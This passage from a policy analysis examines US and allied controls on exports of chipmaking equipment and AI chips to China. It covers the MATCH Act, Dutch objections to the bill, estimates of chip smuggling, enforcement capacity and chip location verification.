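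The China-wide rule would be hard for European allies to adopt. German officials told Allen and Goldston that Germany's export controls in principle apply to every country, and that singling one out requires sanctions. All member states must agree to EU sanctions, so one government friendly to Beijing could block them. The Dutch could get much the same result by keeping a control list that names no country and refusing every application to export to China, but the policy would then depend on which government was in office.

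### What the MATCH Act would do

In April 2026, members of Congress from both parties introduced a bill under which the United States would stop waiting for allied governments to act. The U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026) would give officials 60 days to list the equipment it covers. Under a test close to Khan's definition of a chokepoint, a tool would be listed if neither China nor any other "country of concern" makes it in high volume and with capabilities comparable to the market leader's. All immersion lithography machines would be listed whatever their performance, as would machines for cryogenic etching and cobalt deposition. Chinese buyers could not get licences for any of these tools, though existing foreign-owned factories in China would be exempt.

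The bill sets even stricter rules for any Chinese-owned plant that makes advanced chips, and for every facility of Huawei, Hua Hong, SMIC, the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, or any Chinese toolmaker. These facilities could not buy any goods subject to American export rules, even unlisted ones, and any amount of controlled American content would bring foreign goods under those rules. Nobody could service their machines either, which includes repairs, software updates, training and remote advice.

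Washington would have 150 days to persuade every allied country that makes such equipment to adopt the same controls, or others with the same practical effect. Officials could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if they certified that an ally was taking concrete steps and that the delay served national security. Once the deadline passed, they would have to apply American controls to the ally's exports, either through the foreign direct product rule or by restricting the American components in its machines. They could lift these controls once the ally had adopted its own.

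The Senate version of the MATCH Act puts more emphasis on "positive incentives" for allies than the House version does, but ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* finds the two identical in substance. ChinaTalk also expects the bill to make the controls almost permanent, since no president could undo them alone. That prediction seems too strong, because the House text as introduced would expire after five years.

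The ban on servicing could have the largest effect. American toolmakers already cannot service machines in advanced Chinese factories, while ASML and Tokyo Electron keep staff there full time. Some experts think the machines would stop working within a year without these staff. ChinaTalk is more doubtful, because most of the field engineers are Chinese and could go to work for the factories. Parts would be harder to replace. An immersion scanner needs a new laser from time to time, usually from ASML's subsidiary Cymer or Japan's Gigaphoton. A Chinese company, RSLaser, might be able to supply substitutes, but nobody seems to know how well they would work. Chinese firms are close to making adequate etching and deposition tools, but not lithography machines, so the ban, if it worked, would do most of its damage in lithography.

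### The case for and against compulsion

Kilcrease had warned against this approach in her 2023 article for War on the Rocks. She wrote that the worst outcome would be for Washington to fail to win over its allies and then extend its own rules to their toolmakers. She thought even a partial or mostly symbolic deal would be better. European governments already resented American sanctions that punished their companies for trade that was legal in Europe, and this resentment had helped produce an EU law allowing retaliation against economic coercion.

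The MATCH Act borrows her idea of exempting allies once they adopt similar controls. But the governments that accepted that offer for controls on Russia already wanted to act. The Dutch and Japanese governments would be adopting rules they had declined, to keep Washington from imposing them.

Her own think tank, CNAS, has since published the opposite view. *MATCHing Policy to Strategy* (2026), by Janet Egan and Michelle Nie, calls the bill's diplomatic downsides "real but justified". Their best argument is that allies face a coordination problem. Even a government worried about China does not want to be the first to give up such a large market, and a common deadline would mean that nobody had to go first. Egan and Nie also reject the objection that tighter controls would push China to develop its own tools, arguing that Chinese engineers already learn to build tools from the foreign ones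 they buy and have serviced.

They are less convincing when they say that alliances have survived so many shocks that one more is unlikely to break them. ChinaTalk makes the same point, comparing the bill with American threats to annex Greenland and leave NATO. An alliance might well survive, but its members may not keep cooperating on enforcement. If Kilcrease is right that goodwill helped produce the 2023 deal, the earlier shocks are a reason to expect less cooperation this time.

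History offers some support to both sides. Ronald Reagan gave way in the quarrel over the Soviet gas pipeline and withdrew the sanctions within months. ChinaTalk argues that the MATCH Act is different because it follows years of negotiation and threatens the revenue of a few companies rather than Europe's energy supply. CoCom also had some compulsion behind it. Just Security points out that under a 1951 law, the United States could end all aid to any country that let controlled goods reach the Soviet bloc. But unlike Western Europe at that time, the Netherlands does not need American aid.

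Washington has already used a milder version of this threat. In December 2024 it extended its rules to chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory from South Korea because Seoul had no equivalent controls, and left open an exemption if Seoul adopted some. South Korea had amended its trade law that August to let it join controls agreed by a smaller group of countries, but had not used the new power by March 2025. The threat evidently did not bring quick agreement, though a few months is too short to say that it failed.

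A companion bill, the STRIDE Act, relies on negotiation. It would direct the State Department to agree with allies on a "shared set of objectives" for the whole chip supply chain, including machines, design software and chemicals such as photoresists. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved both bills in the spring of 2026. Just Security hopes STRIDE could lead to a new CoCom of six members (the United States, Japan, the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan). To attract the other five, Washington could offer better access to its market. It has done this with Taiwan, whose trade agreement with the United States obliges it to write the foreign direct product rule into its own export controls.

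That agreement would fill one of the largest gaps that Allen and Goldston found, and Washington got it by bargaining. But Taiwan may be an unusually willing partner, since it depends heavily on American support against China. Just Security still urges Congress to pass both bills rather than rely on bargaining alone, with the MATCH Act putting pressure on any country that refuses the incentives.

### The Dutch response

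The Dutch government has been lobbying against the MATCH Act for months, and in November 2026 it became much more outspoken. It called the bill's reach over ASML's sales unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). On 26 November, the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the bill went "way too far" and would put Europe at a disadvantage. "We will not simply be told what to do," he said (Stan, 2026, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*). He said he would ask the American administration not to enforce the bill if Congress passed it.

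Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise" on 2 December, objecting that it was unilateral and reached beyond American jurisdiction, according to Reuters' *Dutch PM calls proposed US curbs on chipmaking exports to China* (2026). He planned to raise it with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami later that month, according to Xinhua's *Le PM néerlandais critique le projet américain de nouvelles restrictions* (2026). Dutch members of parliament also wrote to Congress, arguing that Washington could undermine the technological advantage it wants to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). The EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that allies must agree on export controls rather than impose them on one another.

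These objections are about both sovereignty and money. China accounts for about 20% of ASML's sales, and JPMorgan estimates that the bill would cut its expected 2028 revenue by 10%, according to 葉 (2026), in *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the threatened sales at up to $9 billion.

If the United States ordered ASML to stop servicing its Chinese customers, ASML could also break Chinese law by obeying. In April 2026 China issued regulations that let it forbid foreign companies operating there from complying with foreign laws it considers improperly extraterritorial. Just Security argues that the Dutch could avoid this conflict by adopting the same controls themselves, since ASML would then be obeying the law of its own country. That might protect the company from these regulations, but Beijing has other ways to retaliate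 against the Netherlands.

The Dutch position is less absolute than it sounds. Jetten did not dispute that sales of advanced technology raise security concerns, but argued that existing agreements already deal with them. The Netherlands also criticised American restrictions in 2023 before introducing its own controls that year, as Stan notes, and has tightened them several times since. Supporters of the bill can reasonably read this as evidence that pressure works. But it worked in private negotiations, which let the Dutch government present the result as its own decision. That would be harder under a public deadline set by Congress.

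Congress had not voted on the bill by 5 December 2026. Its negotiators were trying to attach the bill to the annual defence act for fiscal year 2027 and pass it before the holiday recess. The Dutch news agency ANP expected a vote in mid-December and thought the bill was almost certain to pass as long as it stayed in the defence package, according to Dagblad010's *Jetten haalt bij Macron uit naar VS-plan exportbeperking ASML* (2026). A senior European official said that when the EU complained, the White House replied only that the bill was Congress's initiative.

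### American chips for China

Congress has been asking allies to sell less to China, but since December 2025 the Trump administration has relaxed its own limits on selling AI chips there, most notably Nvidia's H200. BIS did tighten one rule in November 2026, on Chinese companies that rent chips abroad. A Dutch minister can still object that ASML is being asked to give up Chinese customers when Nvidia is not.

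Egan and Nie, who support the MATCH Act, accept much of this complaint. They call it "a hard ask" to expect allied firms to forgo Chinese revenue while American firms sell freely, and say that Washington must be willing to tighten its chip controls too. They also report that allies are confused about what the United States wants, because the administration seems open to business with China while Congress proposes new restrictions. These mixed signals make it harder to explain convincingly why the controls matter for allied security, an explanation Allen and Goldston thought was missing.

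Khan argues coherently for keeping China dependent by selling it chips while withholding the machines that make them, but the benefits and costs would fall on different countries. Nvidia would keep its Chinese customers partly because ASML and Tokyo Electron had given up theirs. The American request is fairer on equipment alone, since American toolmakers already accept limits on servicing that their foreign competitors do not.

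ChinaTalk sees the bill as a way to set minimum controls that would hold whatever chips the president agreed to sell China. He could not offer chipmaking machines in a deal, and he could tell Chinese negotiators that Congress had left him no choice. But the same administration would have to enforce the law against ASML and Tokyo Electron, and ChinaTalk expects it to do little more than it must. Sjoerdsma's plan to ask Washington not to enforce the act may therefore be more realistic than it sounds.

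## Smuggling, shell companies and other leaks

An agreement between governments controls the first sale of a chip. After that, the chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and several resellers, some in countries outside any coalition. Restricted computing power has reached China through shell companies, smuggling, foundries that did not know who their real customer was, and data centres abroad.

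### Four ways around the controls

A shell company hides the identity of the buyer. When American controls applied only to named organisations and military uses, a Chinese shell company was enough to get around them, and the National University of Defense Technology obtained Intel processors this way. *Silicon Twist*, a 2022 CSET study, showed that other Chinese military bodies and state-owned defence companies were also acquiring American chips despite the rules on who could have them, according to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025).

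The October 2022 controls banned sales of the best chips to everyone in China, so a shell company buying them now has to be outside the country, and someone has to smuggle the chips in. In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people with illegally moving $2.5 billion worth of American servers and AI technology to China, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026). In a smaller 2024 case, a broker reportedly handled a $120 million order for servers with 2,400 Nvidia H100 chips, or $50,000 per chip. At that price, $2.5 billion would buy about 50,000 chips.

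A Chinese designer can also have its chips made abroad under another company's name. TSMC is not allowed to make advanced chips for Huawei, yet Grunewald and Fist cite reports that it made two to three million dies for Huawei's Ascend processors. The orders presumably came from another company. With two dies in each processor and a quarter lost in packaging, that would be enough for 750,000 to 1.1 million processors. TSMC alerted the US government to a possible violation in October 2024, and Reuters reported the following April that the company could face a fine of $1 billion or more.

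The last route was legal for years. The 2022 ban covered even American-owned data centres in China, as Allen noted for CSIS, but it did not stop Chinese companies from using the same chips in other countries. He warned that year about Chinese-owned data centres abroad. According to Foreign Policy's *Chinese Firms Are Evading Chip Controls* (2023), blacklisted organisations, including China's top nuclear weapons laboratory, had reportedly gained access to restricted chips through smuggling and cloud rental by June 2023. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, cited more recent reports of Chinese developers using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

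BIS responded to this problem with its November 2026 rule on remote access, but Janet Egan and Lennart Heim have argued in a CNAS article that America should rent AI chips to China rather than sell them, because a cloud provider can cut off a customer and nobody can take back a chip after selling it.

### How many chips were smuggled in 2024?

Grunewald and Fist made the most detailed public estimate of smuggling, in a working paper that CNAS published in June 2025. They begin with four lines of evidence that smuggling happens on a large scale.

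Chinese traders have a long record of evading American controls. Shipments of American chips from China to Russia rose from $51 million in 2021 to more than $570 million in 2022, despite sanctions. Chinese AI developers also have a motive to buy smuggled chips. Of 22 notable AI models built entirely in China by 2025, only two were trained on Chinese chips, and the best banned chip was about seven times as powerful for training as the best one Nvidia could legally sell in China.

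The third line of evidence is journalism. Six news outlets independently reported large-scale smuggling, including the $120 million order and another worth $103 million. Singapore arrested three people over $390 million worth of servers. Smuggled chips reportedly cost little more than legal chips do in the United States and arrived within weeks, which suggests a well-supplied market. One Chinese start-up founder thought there were more than 100,000 H100s in China.

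For the fourth estimate, Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 57 listings for banned servers and 75 for individual cards. Among sellers who disclosed their stock, the average was about 1,200 chips per server listing and 400 per card listing. Applying those averages to every listing gives roughly 100,000 chips. This is the weakest of the four estimates, as they partly concede. Some listings are probably fake, several sellers may be advertising the same stock, and the largest deals are unlikely to appear online.

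To estimate a total, they built a Monte Carlo model. It picks a value for each unknown from a plausible range, multiplies the values together, and repeats the process many times to produce a spread of possible totals. The model has two smuggling routes:

| Route | Unknown | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Small sellers | Number of sellers in China | 38 to 150 |
| Small sellers | Chips per seller per month | 17 to 1,000 |
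| Cloud companies used as fronts | Number of companies | 1 to 10 |
| Cloud companies used as fronts | Chips each one orders per year | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| Cloud companies used as fronts | Share sent on to China | 40% to 99% |

They gave a 75% chance that only the small sellers mattered in 2024, a 20% chance that both routes did, and a 5% chance that the whole approach was wrong. Their estimate ranged from 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips, with a median of about 140,000.

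The median depends heavily on how many chips each seller handles, for which there is little evidence. News reports suggested an average of about 200 chips per seller per year, which the model uses as the bottom of the range. The *Wall Street Journal* found 70 sellers, and if each sold 200 chips, the total would be only 14,000. Grunewald and Fist went higher because reporters had uncovered single deals of 2,000 to 4,800 chips, and some sellers described monthly orders in the hundreds. That is reasonable, but it means the median depends largely on their judgement of how typical the big deals are. In October 2023 they had given even odds that a concerted effort would smuggle more than 12,500 chips in 2024, so the later reporting led them to raise their median more than tenfold.

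Grunewald and Fist say their figure is an extrapolation from known cases, not a count of confirmed ones. They also accept that they probably underestimate the difficulties of smuggling, because they concentrated on how it could succeed. A model like this can show that six-figure totals are plausible, but not that they happened, who has the chips, or whether the trade is growing. The March 2026 prosecution makes the higher figures easier to believe, since one alleged scheme would account for about a third of the median, though the scheme may have run for more than a year.

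If the estimate is right, smuggled chips provided 1% to 40% of the training computing power China acquired in 2024, with a median of 10%. For running finished models, the range was 1% to 30%, with a median of 6%. The comparison includes about a million H20 chips that Nvidia sold legally and Huawei processors made by SMIC and TSMC. It excludes chips China already had and those its companies rented abroad.

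By these figures, the TSMC leak may have been larger than a year of smuggling. The dies were enough for at least 750,000 processors, more than five times the median estimate of chips smuggled in a year. Grunewald and Fist estimate that the best banned chip is two to three times as powerful as the best Chinese one, which would not offset the difference in numbers.

### Nvidia's denials

Nvidia makes nearly all the chips in the reported cases, and for years it denied that its most advanced ones were reaching China illegally. It said it required partners to follow the export rules and illicit trade would be "a burden on our business, not a benefit". Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, changed that position on 3 December 2026, when he told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (NPR, *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*,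 2026).

Huang still denies that Nvidia knowingly diverted any chips or broke export rules. He blamed a supply chain too complicated to follow and said the leak came from "our customers' customers' customer", according to AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Much of the hearing was about Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. Huang said he learned in 2024 that American officials were investigating whether it had diverted chips to China. Nvidia tried to inspect the shipments, got the impression that Megaspeed did not want it to look in every box, and stopped selling to the company in June 2025.

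Nvidia says it has found no proof against Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing, and the Justice Department is still investigating. If investigators find large-scale diversion, it would be an example of the cloud-company route, which Grunewald and Fist thought had only about a one-in-five chance of mattering in 2024. That would be a reason to raise their estimate.

### Distributors, inspectors and fines

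*Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, a CSIS study by Barath Harithas, divides smuggling into four stages: buying the chips, evading customs controls, leaving port, and transshipping through other countries. Harithas identifies 11 possible tactics and concludes that evasion is probably more common than people suspect, because smugglers can combine them. The study is better evidence of how chips could be smuggled than of how many are, since smugglers may rarely use some of the tactics.

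Harithas wants the US government to certify chip distributors and require them to use approved shipping companies. The shippers would use digital paperwork and tell BIS about any late consignment, so that inspectors knew where to look. This would add costs for honest distributors and mainly protect the first sale. Grunewald and Fist think most smuggling happens after distributors have sold the chips. They would therefore require owners to notify BIS whenever more than 100 controlled chips change hands or location abroad over three months. They expect the cost to be small, because large sellers probably track this information already. Smugglers are unlikely to report themselves, but BIS could then penalise them for not reporting.

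BIS would need staff to read all these notices. It has fewer than 600 employees to police every American export with both civilian and military uses, Allen wrote in CSIS's *Mismatch of Strategy and Budgets in AI Chip Export Controls*, published before the November 2024 election. Grunewald and Fist add that one BIS officer covers all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. They put the agency's budget at $191 million, somewhat less than Allen and Goldston's figure for 2024, with about $55 million of it for enforcement. They estimate that smugglers made more than twice that enforcement budget in profit on three reported deals.

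The White House asked Congress for $313 million for BIS in fiscal year 2026. Grunewald and Fist supported the request and cited a CSIS recommendation to add another $25 million for data systems and analysts. They think fines could cover the whole increase if BIS penalised the smuggling of as few as 2,100 H100s a year. Allen also wants more help from American intelligence agencies, which he says did much to enforce export controls during the Cold War.

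Existing law allows much larger fines than the $500,000 one against GlobalFoundries. In 2023 BIS fined Seagate $300 million for selling hard drives to Huawei. But criminal penalties require a wilful violation, and BIS is reportedly reluctant to impose civil ones on a company that may not have known where its goods were going, which gives companies a reason not to find out. Senate investigators recommended in December 2024 that BIS treat a failure to look into obvious warning signs as a knowing violation. That would put pressure on Nvidia and the big server makers, but not on a shell company with no assets or business in the United States.

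Grunewald and Fist propose reaching people further down the chain by paying informants. They model this on the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalty and has paid more than $2.2 billion to 444 of them. Foreigners could also claim the rewards, which matters because most violations probably happen abroad.

### Checking where a chip is

An AI chip can help prove its own location. Grunewald and Fist prefer a method in which a trusted server sends the chip a signal and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within five milliseconds cannot be more than about 750 kilometres away. With several servers, the owner could show that a chip was in Malaysia, for example, rather than China. Nvidia could add the feature through a software update, and the check would not give Nvidia access to the owner's data.

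The method has limits. A slow reply may just mean a slow network, and near the Chinese border the estimated distance might not show which country the chip is in. A chip that stops replying may already be in China, although investigators would at least know who had bought it.

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require such checks within six months. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 is looser. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that it gives the Commerce Department up to a year and lets it choose other methods, such as periodic audits. Rehman, a blogger with no legal background, argues that audits must be random or at very short notice, since owners could otherwise move the evidence. The $120 million order supports this argument. Those chips reportedly spent some weeks in a Malaysian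 data centre before going to China, so an inspector who came soon after delivery would have found nothing missing.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use software that can track its processors for government audits, which makes it hard to see how tracking could be infeasible. Opponents also fear that the bill would reduce exports. Three companies that wrote to Congress in support of the bill make location technology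 and would profit from its passage.

The act was close to passing by 5 December 2026. Scott had agreed on 3 December to attach it, the MATCH Act and the AI Overwatch Act to the annual defence bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The AI Overwatch Act would ban, for at least 18 months, sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, a generation beyond the H200. It would also restrict remote access. Negotiators had softened the MATCH Act so that ASML could service restricted machines in China with American permission.

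### Which leaks a coalition would close

A wider coalition would help most with customers who hide their identity. Only a few foundries can make advanced AI chips, and they are in countries that the coalition needs anyway. If Taiwan used its own law to require TSMC to establish who would ultimately receive the chips in each large order, Huawei would have few other foundries to buy from.

Smuggling is harder to stop, because Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand are not among the countries whose firms give the coalition its power, and more cooperation among the Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan would do little about a warehouse in Malaysia. Coalition membership would help in some places, since traders told the *Financial Times* that merchants in Japan, as well as in Malaysia and Indonesia, had shipped Nvidia hardware to Hong Kong. Harithas proposes regional teams that combine BIS experts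 with customs officers from other countries, and those countries would not need to join a coalition. Singapore has already acted on its own by charging its three suspects with fraud.

Washington can also put pressure on the transit countries. Nash (2026) reports in *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* that the Commerce Department has restricted seven Asian firms. However, smugglers can replace a blacklisted company with a new one. Grunewald and Fist mention the harsher option of extending the chip ban to countries that smugglers commonly use, but that would hurt every legitimate buyer there and reduce Nvidia's sales. Location checks are more promising because they work wherever the chip goes, even if the local government does nothing.

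They would do nothing about rented computing, though, because a rented chip is where its owner says it is. Identifying the customer is mostly the job of cloud companies in countries outside the coalition. The producing countries could make these checks a condition of selling the chips, but they would still depend on a provider in Malaysia, for example, to notice that a customer was a front for a Chinese laboratory.

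Chipmaking machines are much easier to control than AI chips because there are far fewer of them and they need servicing and spare parts for as long as the factory runs. A smuggler who gets a server into China, by contrast, can sell it and disappear.
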